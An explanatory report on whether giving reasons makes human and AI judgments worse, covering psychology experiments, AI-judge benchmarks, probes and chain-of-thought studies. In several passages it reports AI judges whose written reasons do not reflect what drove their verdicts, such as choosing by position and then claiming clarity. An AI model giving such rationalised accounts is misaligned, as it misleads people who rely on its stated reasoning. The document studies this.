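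In reply, Dijksterhuis and colleagues accused Newell and Shanks of cherry-picking and pointed to the meta-analysis by Strick and colleagues. Shanks and Newell responded in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, citing Nieuwenstein and van Rijn's failure to find the effect under the conditions the meta-analysis recommended. The experiment with 399 students later strengthened that response. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues warned against dismissing unconscious influences altogether. Shanks and Newell conceded that these critics had cited some impressive evidence for such influences, from research on people who learn to sort objects into categories without being able to state the rule.

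Uhlmann, in *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, argued that the experiments on reasons analysis fit the idea that people can't observe the true basis of their preferences. Shanks and Newell accept that people who give reasons make objectively poorer decisions and sometimes regret them more, but deny that this reveals an unconscious influence. A student may know what she likes about a jam when she first tastes it, then think of different reasons and be just as aware of those. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* lends their view some support. In five studies, people's reports of how they had made a choice were often highly accurate when compared with computer models of the choices.

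Both sides accept that giving reasons can make judgments worse, and this part of the dispute is about why. That makes the research easier to apply to AI judges, because researchers can ask whether writing out reasons could lead a language model to a worse verdict without assuming that it has an unconscious mind.

### How much confidence does each claim deserve?

The evidence is strongest for verbal overshadowing, at least when people describe a face after a delay, because many laboratories tested it with a procedure fixed in advance. There is very little support for the claim that distraction beats careful thought. The largest experiment found no advantage under the conditions that the theory's supporters had recommended, although a small one is still possible.

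We can be moderately confident that giving reasons harms preferences for things like art, whose appeal is hard to put into words, and less confident for anything else. Several research groups have found harm of some kind, but explaining helped people judge photographs, and Langbehn found no harm in five experiments on sports forecasts. The size of the effect is especially uncertain without a large replication of the original experiments. If the true effect were half as large as in the jam experiment, a replication would need about 200 participants to detect it as reliably as an experiment with 49 would detect the full effect.

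## Why might giving reasons make a judgment worse?

Wilson and colleagues start from the idea that people often know what they like without knowing why. Someone looking at a painting weighs its features without being aware of it, usually in a way that suits her. If an experimenter asks for her reasons, she gives ones that come to mind easily and sound plausible. In their example, a person likes a Monet at first. When she tries to explain her reaction, the easiest things to put into words are that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a boring subject. She may then decide that she likes the painting less.

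Giving reasons could make a judgment worse by changing how much weight a person gives each feature, or by committing them to a conclusion they would not otherwise have reached. Wilson and Schooler's experiment on college courses suggests that going through many features could also make the options look more alike. All three could happen to an AI judge that writes out its reasoning, but each would need a different remedy.

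### Reasons can change how much each feature counts

Suppose a reader compares two stories. Story A is moving and surprising but loosely built, while story B is well built but rather flat. She would score them like this out of ten:

| | Feeling | Surprise | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Story B | 5 | 5 | 9 |

She cares most about feeling, so her weights for the three qualities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding up gives:

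A = 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.9

B = 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.8

She prefers A. Now a friend asks her to explain her choice. Structure is the easiest quality to discuss, because she can point to the subplot that goes nowhere, and her weights become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6:

A = 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.4

B = 0.2 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.4

She now prefers B, although she has not changed her mind about any quality of either story. A much smaller shift would have been enough, because if feeling and surprise keep their relative importance, she prefers B once the weight on structure passes about 0.34.

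Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone (1996), in *Reasoning and the weighting of attributes in attitude judgments*, looked for changes like this in people's judgments of faces. In one experiment, participants rated how much they liked 64 cartoon faces that varied in six features, each with two versions, such as a straight or crooked nose. In another, they rated 60 college yearbook photographs, which also varied along six dimensions. Half of the participants had to think about why they liked each face before rating it. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much weight each person gave each feature.

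People who gave reasons weighted features less consistently, which supports only part of Wilson's account. We would expect this if a different reason came to mind for each face, such as the nose on one and the eyebrows on the next, but it doesn't show a general move towards features that are easy to describe.

Practice seems to steady people's judgments. *Featural processing in face preferences* (Halberstadt, Goldstone and Levine, 2003) had students rate the same faces repeatedly, without asking them for reasons. The feature that mattered most to each student gained influence over time, while the others changed less. It also notes that the earlier study gained nothing by allowing for combinations of features, so adding up weighted features seems a fair description of how people judge simple faces. That may describe their judgments of stories less well, because a loose structure could be a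 flaw in a thriller but a virtue in a dream sequence.

AI judges often receive instructions much like those in the experiments on reasons analysis. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces an influential prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. The judge has to consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and compare the two answers in a short explanation before giving its verdict. Level of detail is easier to write about than creativity, because the judge can point to a fact that one answer includes and the other lacks. If the judge bases its verdict on the explanation, it may give detail more weight than the people whose choices it is supposed to predict did.

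If reasoning makes the weights a judge gives to different criteria erratic, a majority vote over several chains of thought can smooth them out, but it can't correct a consistent bias towards, say, structure.

The best evidence that weights matter in AI judges comes from *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 21 judges to pick the better answer in 50,013 pairs and, separately, to say which answer had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, humour and factual accuracy. They asked each quality question twice, swapping the order of the answers, and kept only the comparisons where the judge gave the same definite reply both times. They left two small models out of the main comparison because those models usually chose whichever answer came second.

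Two judges agreed on 91.9% of these comparisons when they picked the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they picked different winners. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent reply found the first more insightful. The judges disagreed about whether specificity or insight made for a better answer.

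Cao and colleagues then estimated how heavily each quality counted in each judge's verdicts. Separate halves of one judge's verdicts gave similar weights, but the weights varied considerably between judges. For example, following instructions counted more than correctness in the verdicts of one of Google's Gemma models, while empathy counted more than correctness in another's.

Different weights don't fully explain the disagreement, though. Judges that picked different winners agreed much less about some of the most important qualities, at 66.0% for the correctness of the final answer and 64.2% for factual accuracy. The high overall agreement also depends on discarding inconsistent replies. When the researchers used only one reply to each question, judges agreed on 76.5% of qualities, about the same as their 76.7% agreement on winners. The study also compares different judges, rather than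 one judge with and without reasoning. Its results make it plausible that a change of weights could change a verdict, but it doesn't test whether reasoning causes such a change.

### Rating many features can make the options look alike

Averaging scores across many qualities could produce the moderating effect that Wilson and Schooler proposed. Suppose readers care only about feeling, and prefer story A to story B because it scores 3 points higher on that quality. A judge rates both stories on feeling and nine other qualities, finds them equal on the other nine, and averages the ten scores. The gap shrinks to 0.3 points. The judge still prefers A, but four one-point errors in B's favour would now reverse the result.

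AI judges seem to make many errors like these. In Cao and colleagues' main comparison, the 19 judges gave a definite reply that stayed the same whichever answer came first for only 27% to 64% of the qualities, depending on the judge. For the rest, the judge either found no clear difference or changed its reply when the answers were swapped. A judge that works through a checklist in a single chain of thought sees the answers in only one order, so it can't discard its unstable ratings.

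Longer checklists may also add little information. Cao and colleagues chose the weights for each quality that best predicted the reference labels (the verdicts they counted as correct). With six qualities, the accuracy of one small judge rose from 63.8% to 68.6%. With all 87, it rose only to 69.5%. The extra qualities did no harm here because the fitting procedure could give useless ones very little weight. A judge that gives every checklist item about equal weight can't discount the useless ones in this way.

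It is less clear that reasoning makes a language model's final verdict more moderate. Sharpening, in which a judge's probabilities concentrate on one verdict after it reasons, would make the verdict more extreme. Both effects could occur together if a judge rated two stories almost equally on its checklist and then chose a winner with near certainty.

### A stated reason can commit the judge

In several studies, Wilson and colleagues found that people who give reasons often adopt the attitude those reasons imply, and that this new attitude predicts their later behaviour poorly.

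Giving reasons shouldn't change people's attitudes if they pick reasons to suit what they already feel. Wilson and colleagues expect attitudes to change mainly when people know little about the subject, when their feelings and beliefs conflict, or when a contrary reason happens to be prominent. They cite a study by Wilson, Kraft and Dunn (1989), in which people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not. The less knowledgeable people were more likely to think of conflicting reasons.

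A language model could become committed to a reason more literally than a person does, because each sentence it writes helps determine what it writes next. If it starts by saying that story B has the clearer structure, it is likely to continue praising B, and a paragraph praising B is most likely to end in a verdict for B. The outcome could therefore depend largely on which remark the model happened to make early on. A judge's verdict also goes straight into a leaderboard or a training run, which leaves no time for the effect to fade as it may in people, whose original feelings may return over the following weeks.

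The verdict could also influence the reasons. Lu (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found that models produce reasoning to fit an evaluation already present in their internal state, even when this makes the reasoning less accurate. This would help explain why the judge that Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained became better at naming the winner but worse on the individual criteria.

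An experiment could test whether stated reasons shape a judge's verdict or merely follow from it by asking for the verdict before the explanation. If stating reasons commits the judge to a verdict, changing the order should change some verdicts. If the reasons merely follow an evaluation the judge has already made, the order should matter little, and writing the reasons should neither help nor hurt accuracy much.

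### Do models hold better judgments than they express?

On Wilson's account, analyzing reasons worsens people's judgments by leading them away from a sound first impression. For something similar to happen in a language model, the model would need to contain better information than its verdict reflects. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict human labels from the numbers inside the model as it processes a text. Training the probe does not change the model.

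*JudgeBreak* (2026) compared probes with reward models and a prompted judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in 95 settings, including creative writing, summaries, safety and ten languages. Probes on Qwen3-32B averaged 78.1% pairwise accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the best of these other judges. Probes came first in only 43 of the 95 settings, so their higher average must come from winning some by a wide margin. The widest margin was on creative writing annotated by experts, where probes reached 96% accuracy and reward models 11–15%.

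The probes learned from labelled examples, while GPT-5.4, the prompted judge, received none. The reward models had also learned from labels, but these reflected a narrower idea of quality. Even a few relevant labels could matter a lot. On creative writing, a reward model that is right 11–15% of the time would be right 85–89% of the time if all its verdicts were reversed, and a handful of labels would be enough to show that they needed reversing. GPT-5.4 also closed part of the gap on some tasks after the researchers optimised its prompt. Since GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B are different networks, the comparison can't show that GPT-5.4 held information it failed to use.

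*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) avoids this last problem by comparing each judge's verdicts with a probe on the same judge. The table gives average accuracy for 50 judges on five of the paper's eight tests. The verdicts combine both orders of the answers. The length column shows how well a classifier could predict the human labels from the answers' lengths alone.

| Test | Length alone | Judge's verdict | Probe |
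|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar (adversarial part) | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

Probes had a large advantage on the tests where length predicted the right answer. One was the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer is deliberately the one that looks better. On Arena and HH-RLHF, collections of ordinary human preferences, probes did about as well as the verdicts or slightly worse. Length does not fully explain the probes' results, because the LLMBar probe still reached 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

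Part of the probes' advantage also comes from training on human labels. In a separate comparison where every method had the same number of labels, judges averaged 55.0% before any training and probes averaged 63.4%. Judges fine-tuned on the labels with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters, outperformed the probes, averaging 72.4%.

Some evidence suggests that models hold useful information that can be extracted without labels. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) describes probes that learn by comparing a network's internal states for alternative answers and finding the differences that stand out. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that these unsupervised probes, like supervised ones, extracted preferences more accurately than the models' generated judgments did. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* also found that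 small models' internal states contain rich signals about quality, even though the models are weak at generating text.

So a model may well have something like a sound first impression that reasoning could spoil, especially where surface features are misleading. These studies don't test whether reasoning does spoil it, because they compare verdicts with internal states rather than comparing verdicts given with and without reasons.

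### How do people and language models differ?

Most students in the jam experiment wrote their reasons partly from memory. A language model has both stories in its input while it reasons, so it can reread a passage to check it. Verbal overshadowing, which depends on memory, is therefore a poor guide to how AI judges will behave.

An AI judge also differs from a student tasting jam because it has to predict other people's feelings, while she can consult her own.

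Reasoning could harm a model's judgment in a similar way, even if the model has no feelings to disrupt, because the associations it learned in training could play a similar part. It may have learned that readers enjoy a certain kind of prose without being able to explain why very well. Its explanations draw on what people have written, such as book reviews. If reviewers write more about plot holes than about mood because plot holes are easier to describe, the model's reasoning may also give plot holes too much weight.

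Perhaps the most important difference is that developers can teach a model which reasons predict people's choices. The students in the jam and poster experiments received no such feedback. Cao and colleagues kept their judges' ratings of individual qualities and adjusted only the weights on those ratings to fit the reference labels. Average accuracy on new pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With 256 labels from each source of data, adjusting the weights worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges on which they compared the two methods.

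Just telling a judge what to look for can also help. When Cao and colleagues put the six most predictive qualities into the prompt and left the judge to weigh them, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.0 points on the same four judges. Those qualities were chosen because they predict the labels, which makes them very different from whatever reasons come to mind first.

But weights that suit one set of labels can fail badly on another. Choosing the more verbose answer matches 79% of the labels in Nectar, a collection labelled by AI, but only 27% in the PPE Best-of-K benchmark. Many of the study's labels came from people, but others came from AI models or benchmarks, so the average gain is not purely a gain in predicting human choices.

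A judge's written reasons may also have little to do with what drives its verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram traced part of their judges' position bias to a small set of attention heads, components that carry information between parts of a text. Switching off these heads reduced the bias by 33–54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. A judge with this bias could pick an answer because of its position and then write that it was clearer, much as the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment said they had chosen stockings for their quality. A judge's chain of thought is therefore an unreliable guide to whether reasoning made its verdict worse, and comparing its verdicts with and without reasoning is a better test.

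## Do language models get worse at the tasks where thinking hurts people?

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) compared language models with and without written reasoning on six tasks. Psychologists had found that deliberation made people worse at all six. Reasoning clearly hurt the models' performance on three of the tasks and had mixed or negligible effects on the rest. Every task has a correct answer, so none involves a judgment of taste, and the results apply to AI judges only by analogy.

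The model was prompted to reply with only its answer in the direct condition and to reason first in the other. The models date from 2024. All except o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, were ordinary language models not trained to reason at length.

### Hidden grammars, faces and exceptions

In the first task, the model gets 15 strings of letters, such as DGBDC, FDQXDC, DZGBDMR and FDMQUQC, and has to decide whether a new one, such as DGBDQC, follows the same rules. The rules come from a diagram of points joined by lettered arrows, and a string is valid if its letters trace a path from start to finish. The researchers made each invalid string by changing one letter of a valid one. They used 100 diagrams and 4,400 test strings.

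The letter string DGBDQC is valid, but GPT-4o rejected it after writing out its reasoning, which included the false claim that all the examples had seven letters and the observation that this one had only six. People who put their reasoning into words also do worse at this kind of task in some studies but not all.

In the second task, face recognition, the model is given a photorealistic picture of a person and picks the same person from five other pictures. All the faces fit the same description of race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair, so the model can't use those features to tell them apart. The table gives accuracy on both tasks.

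| Model | Letter strings, direct | Letter strings, reasoning | Faces, direct | Faces, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | 97.8% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% | – | – |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

On the letter strings, GPT-4o, which had been by far the best at answering directly, lost the most accuracy. Smaller Llama models lost only about two points, but they had started at 54–60%, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

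The paper's headline figure is a 36.3-point gap between GPT-4o answering directly (94.0%) and o1-preview (57.7%) on the same 440 strings. This compares two different models because the researchers could not switch off o1-preview's reasoning. Reasoning probably still explains most of the gap, since GPT-4o itself fell from 94.0% to 62.5% when it reasoned before answering in a separate test on 440 strings. Having GPT-4o write five lines of thought and vote for the best one raised its score only to 64.6%.

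The losses on faces are harder to explain. Liu and colleagues attribute them to verbal overshadowing. The models had every picture in front of them, unlike the witnesses to the bank robbery, so forgetting can't be the cause. Words may be bad at capturing a face, but something else must also have gone wrong. In a variant where the five faces had different descriptions, which should have made words more useful, GPT-4o fell even further, from 61% to 32%.

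The third task is to learn which of ten vehicles belong to class A and which to class B. The model reads about one vehicle at a time: its licence plate, whether it has two doors or four, its transmission, its seat covers, and a phrase such as "drives on glaciers". It guesses the class and learns whether it was right. It then goes through the list again in a new order, up to 15 times, until it gets every vehicle right. The phrases suggest that cold-climate vehicles are in one class and warm-climate vehicles in the other, but about a fifth of the vehicles break this rule. The licence plates are always reliable, because each plate identifies one vehicle and the earlier answers are still in the prompt.

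| Model | Passes needed, direct | Passes needed, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

With reasoning, GPT-4o did better on the first pass, when it had no earlier answers to look up and a general rule was useful. After that, it kept classifying only about eight out of ten vehicles correctly, the score the climate rule would give. When the researchers told it to ignore the other features and check whether it had seen the plate before, it classified every vehicle correctly on the second pass in all 15 trials, with or without reasoning.

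Of the three tasks, the vehicle task comes closest to Wilson's account of how giving reasons distorts preferences. Climate sounds like a better reason than a licence plate, so the model gave it too much weight when reasoning. Telling the model which feature mattered fixed the problem, but identifying that feature is much harder for the appeal of a poem than for ten vehicles.

### Logic and water glasses

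The fourth task is to judge whether two statements can both be true. For example, "If it rains, then it is always the case that the street is wet" conflicts with "It rains, but it is not the case that the street is wet". It doesn't conflict with "It is not the case that the street is wet", because both could be true on a dry day. People become worse at spotting conflicts if they first explain how the statements could both be true.

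Reasoning helped some models a great deal on this task. On sentences from one standard collection, GPT-4o rose from 53.2% to 93.9% and Llama 3.1 70B from 55.6% to 81.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about two points, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2% to 68.2% and Claude 3 Opus from 62.7% to 58.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that models usually avoid the human failure because they were trained on a lot of formal logic, while the people in the original experiment had no training in it.

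In the fifth task, a picture shows two rectangular glasses, one of them partly full. The model has to choose which of four marks to fill the other glass to so that both start to pour at the same angle. For glasses that are at least half full, the pouring angle depends on the empty height divided by the width. If a glass 4 cm wide and 6 cm tall holds water to a height of 4 cm, the ratio is 2/4. A glass of the same height but 2 cm wide needs the same ratio, so its empty part must be 1 cm high and the water 5 cm high.

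People do better when they imagine tilting the glasses than when they think in words. The models scored 35–42% when they answered directly and 31–40% when they reasoned first, and none of the differences was significant. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have no experience of tilting glasses, so they have no useful intuition for reasoning to disrupt. The test was also too weak to rule out a loss. It had only 100 problems, guessing would score 25%, and even one model's eight-point fall was not significant.

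### Choosing the best apartment

The sixth task is the most like judging a preference, because it requires combining many features into one choice. The model reads descriptions of four apartments, each with 80 statements about different features, and picks the one a tenant would find most desirable. GPT-4o had rated each statement from −5 to 5 for its effect on an average tenant, and the correct apartment is the one with the highest average rating. The table shows accuracy by the gap between the best and second-best apartments' average ratings.

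| Lead of the best apartment | GPT-4o, direct / reasoning | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct / reasoning | Claude 3 Opus, direct / reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.3 | 47% / 45% | 50% / 62% | 35% / 50% |
| 0.3–0.5 | 57% / 56% | 62% / 72% | 57% / 58% |
| 0.5–1 | 80% / 87% | 81% / 95% | 72% / 84% |

Reasoning helped both Claude models throughout, but it helped GPT-4o only when the best apartment was much better than the others. A fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored far worse with reasoning, mainly because it often gave no answer.

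Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to a difference in memory. People in the original experiment saw each statement for a few seconds and then had to rely on an overall impression, while a model can look back at all 320. That is plausible, but the human failure may not be real. It was reported in research claiming that distraction beats careful thought, and later experiments found very little support for that claim. If careful thought doesn't harm people's choices of this kind, it isn't surprising that it didn't harm the models' choices.

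The task also leaves out most of what makes a preference hard to predict. The models were told how much the tenant likes or dislikes each quality, and their reasoning consisted largely of adding up the importance of the features. No tenant actually chose an apartment, and the scoring assumes that features add up independently, although Liu and colleagues admit that a nearby grocery store matters more if the apartment has a kitchen.

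An AI judge choosing between two stories has to work out how much each quality matters to readers and add everything up. The apartment results suggest that reasoning can help with the adding. They don't show whether reasoning would make the judge weigh the qualities wrongly, as it seems to have done with the vehicles.

### When should a human failure carry over to a model?

Liu and colleagues propose looking at why people fail. Reasoning should harm models too if the cause is something they share with people, such as the limits of language or a habit of looking for broad rules, but not if it is a limit that models don't have, such as a short memory or no training in logic. A model may also lack the ability that thinking disrupts in people, as with the water glasses.

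To test whether human failures are a good guide, they compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without chain of thought. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from the earlier results, and none had an average loss as large as that of their own 50. Human failures seem to help find tasks where reasoning does harm, but the test overstates the certainty because it treats the 50 results as independent, although they come from only six tasks. Three of the largest losses also came from Llama on the apartment task, where the main problem was missing answers.

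The explanations for the three tasks where deliberation didn't consistently hurt models are more tentative. Each rests on a single task, and the researchers had to change the tasks to suit models, which they acknowledge may have removed the effect. For instance, a model that had to choose an apartment from partial memories might do worse after deliberating.

### Do newer models still lose accuracy?

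Nobody seems to have repeated the six tasks on models from 2026. Tests of similar abilities suggest that the losses on visual tasks persist in many smaller models but have mostly disappeared from the strongest ones.

*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It tested models on questions about pictures, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. On 2,850 questions, short reasoning significantly lowered accuracy for six of eight openly available models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points, and raised it for one. On a harder set of overlapping shapes, short reasoning barely changed the accuracy of the leading commercial models. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 85.2% to 84.7%, GPT-6 Astra from 91.3% to 93.2%, and Gemini 4 Argon from 96.7% to 96.9%.

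Zhang also shows how the loss happens. Seven open models answered questions about left and right in 151 photographs and in their mirror images, which reverse the correct answer. On a scale from 0 (the answers ignore the picture) to 100 (they always follow it), direct answers averaged 69.6. When the models could still see the mirrored picture but had to continue from the reasoning they had written about the original, without its concluding sentence, their answers followed the text and the average was 3.4.

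This is good evidence that a stated reason can commit a model to a conclusion. It also shows that a model that can look back at the material, as an AI judge can with two stories, won't necessarily use it. But commitment is harmful only if the written claim is worse than the direct answer would have been. On one set of questions about depth in photographs, Phi-3.5-Vision was right 76% of the time when it answered directly, but only 54% of its written claims were right, and its accuracy with reasoning fell to 53%. When Zhang replaced a model's first claim about two overlapping shapes with a true one, five of six models did better than they had by answering directly.

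Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon often followed the new picture when Zhang swapped the original for one that contradicted what they had correctly written.

Reasoning often clearly helps in other visual tests. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) found that reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy at classifying astronomical images from 48.9% to 60.6%, although the smallest model tested did worse. In *PURE* (2026), a test of matching items across listings, reasoning raised the overall accuracy of six models by 5.0 to 13.8 points. Neither test uses faces. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested spatial tasks by having models solve interactive versions of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Going from the lowest to the highest reasoning effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 29.6% to 74.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 67.2% to 83.2%, whereas the results on the water glasses were flat.

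The evidence on rules with exceptions is older and less clear. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed models records of games such as chess and blackjack, played with some undisclosed unusual rules, and asked them to infer the rules. Most models identified over 90% of the normal rules. On one of the unusual chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55–65% of the time, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. The study compared different models rather than the same ones with reasoning on and off, and some of the reasoning models were much smaller than the non-reasoning ones.

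For hidden grammars, there is little recent evidence either way. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) used languages generated much like the letter strings. Language models predicted the next symbol less well than simple programs that count which symbols tend to follow which, whether or not the models reasoned first. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that one recent model, Qwen3.6-27B, did better without thinking on some letter tasks when given a single example, while thinking made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B. SyntaxBench's tasks have explicit rules, such as checking whether a word reads the same backwards, so they don't show whether thinking would still stop a 2026 model from recognising a pattern it can't describe.

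## Do AI judges become more accurate when they reason, and when they reason for longer?

Reasoning makes AI judges more accurate in most tests, but most of those tests require the judge to spot an error in one of the answers. Reasoning has helped much less, and has sometimes made judges less accurate, in tests that compare their scores with people's ratings of quality. In both kinds of test, most of any benefit tends to come from a small amount of reasoning.

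### The same judge with reasoning on and off

RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models and AI judges, contains about 3,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. Jayarao and colleagues ran three small Qwen3 models on it with thinking off and on, showing each pair in both orders. The table gives accuracy without and with thinking.

| Type of item | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
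|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 64.0% / 83.0% | 86.5% / 93.0% | 95.1% / 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 44.5% / 46.6% | 46.6% / 60.1% | 60.1% / 78.8% |
| Safety | 47.8% / 48.1% | 71.6% / 71.7% | 84.2% / 87.7% |
| Maths and code | 51.5% / 70.3% | 65.8% / 86.9% | 77.1% / 96.1% |

The largest model's average over the four categories rose from 79.1% to 89.7% with thinking, which used about 1.8 times as much computation. Jayarao and colleagues' figures show a larger gain on maths and code than on hard chat items at every model size, although they report that hard chat items consistently gained the most. On a sample of M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of the test, thinking raised the average score from 75.57 to 84.45.

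Thinking did little for safety items, where the judge has to prefer answers that refuse dangerous requests and comply with harmless ones. A rubric describing a good refusal helped much more, raising the largest model's accuracy on these items to 95.3% with thinking off. The model probably didn't know exactly which refusals the benchmark counts as good, and it couldn't have worked that out by thinking harder. Similarly, a judge may have to know people's tastes because it can't deduce them.

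Thinking also made the largest model less sensitive to irrelevant features. It kept the same verdict after the answers swapped places on 91.3% of pairs, compared with 83.4% without thinking. In another test, the researchers had a model pad the worse answers. The judge's consistency was 83.5% with thinking and 73.9% without. Thinking seems to have steered the judge away from the more detailed answer, whereas we might expect the opposite if reasoning drew judges towards whatever is easy to describe. But the items in this test all had checkable answers, so the judge could discover that the longer answer was wrong.

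Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with verifiable answers. In one comparison, reasoning raised overall accuracy by 8.3 points for the smallest model, 4.5 for the middle one and 5.7 for the largest. The two larger models wrote about six times as much text when reasoning, and the smallest wrote 19 times as much. Accuracy rose most on maths and coding, but rose little and sometimes fell on safety and knowledge. Even with thinking off, the prompt asked for a short explanation before the verdict, so this experiment compares long reasoning with short reasoning and may understate the difference between reasoning and none.

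Zhang and colleagues also read individual cases and found three patterns, which they illustrate with examples.

Reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something. One problem depended on how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Seven of those numbers are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second 7, so the answer is 8. One response miscounted the 7s in 49. The judge preferred that response for its detailed explanations when it didn't think first, but picked the correct response when it thought and did the calculation.

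Reasoning made no difference when the better answer was obvious. Two responses explained why Mars looks red, one citing iron oxide and the other copper oxide. The judge chose the iron oxide response whether thinking was on or off.

Reasoning did harm when it brought in considerations that shouldn't have counted. For example, on a medical multiple-choice question, the better response chose option D. Without thinking, the judge picked this response, partly because it was detailed and gave a single answer. With thinking, the judge concluded that the question was about sensing vibration and the answer was option I. It then criticised the better response for not fully explaining why a 128 Hz tuning fork is better than a 256 Hz one, and picked the other response.

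The medical example could equally be explained by missing knowledge. The judge worked out its own answer, got it wrong and marked both responses against it. That would help explain why reasoning helped so little on knowledge questions, since a judge that has never learned a fact usually can't derive it. The shorter judgment was right, but for poor reasons. It rewarded detail and decisiveness, and a judge that does this will often be wrong.

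### What the benchmarks count as correct

The version of JudgeBench that Zhang and colleagues used has 620 pairs. Half involve college-level multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and law, and the rest cover reasoning, competition maths and programming. Nearly half of RewardBench is maths or code, and another quarter is safety. RewardBench 2 includes factual errors, maths, safety and instructions with precise constraints. About 28% of the items that Zhang and colleagues took from it are broader, testing whether a judge prefers high-quality, on-topic answers to general requests.

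Even in the chat items, one answer often has an objective fault. Many of RewardBench's hard chat pairs come from LLMBar, and a judge can get those right by checking each answer against the instruction.

These benchmarks therefore provide good evidence that reasoning helps judges find faults, but little evidence on whether it helps them choose between two competent answers that differ mainly in tone, humour or style. Testing that requires labels that come from people's ratings.

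### Agreement with people's ratings

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human raters on 20 datasets, including translations, summaries, recipes and conversations. The collection is called JUDGE-BENCH and is unrelated to JudgeBench. Nine models judged the datasets twice, once told not to explain and once told to think step by step. Reasoning did not consistently improve their agreement with the human raters. For GPT-4o, the average rank correlation with people's graded ratings was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.48 with it. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was 0.43 in both cases.

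Reasoning changed some individual results a great deal. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the agreement between Llama 3.1 70B and the human labels rose from 0.46 to 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from −0.18 to −0.30, so it chose the answer that only looks better even more often. GPT-4o improved slightly on those pairs, but its correlation with people's ratings of recipes fell from 0.78 to 0.67.

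The conversation datasets Persona Chat and Topical Chat come closest to measuring taste, because people rated replies on four qualities, including how engaging they were. With reasoning, GPT-4o's average correlation with those ratings fell from 0.22 to 0.20 on one dataset and from 0.26 to 0.22 on the other, drops too small to mean much. GPT-4o judged these conversations poorly with or without reasoning, since Bavaresco and colleagues estimate that a judge could reach a correlation of about 0.6 despite disagreement among the raters.

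Clear scoring criteria seem to matter more than reasoning. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 5 on BIGGENBench, which covers tasks such as following instructions, using tools and reasoning. Each task has a rubric describing what earns each score and a reference answer that would earn a 5. The researchers removed one or both and measured how closely GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores. They also tried averaging five scores for the same answer.

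| What the judge received | Direct, one score | Direct, average of five | Reasoning, one score | Reasoning, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric and reference answer | 0.636 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.666 |
| Rubric only | 0.612 | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.507 | 0.570 | 0.571 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.378 | 0.422 | 0.466 | 0.487 |

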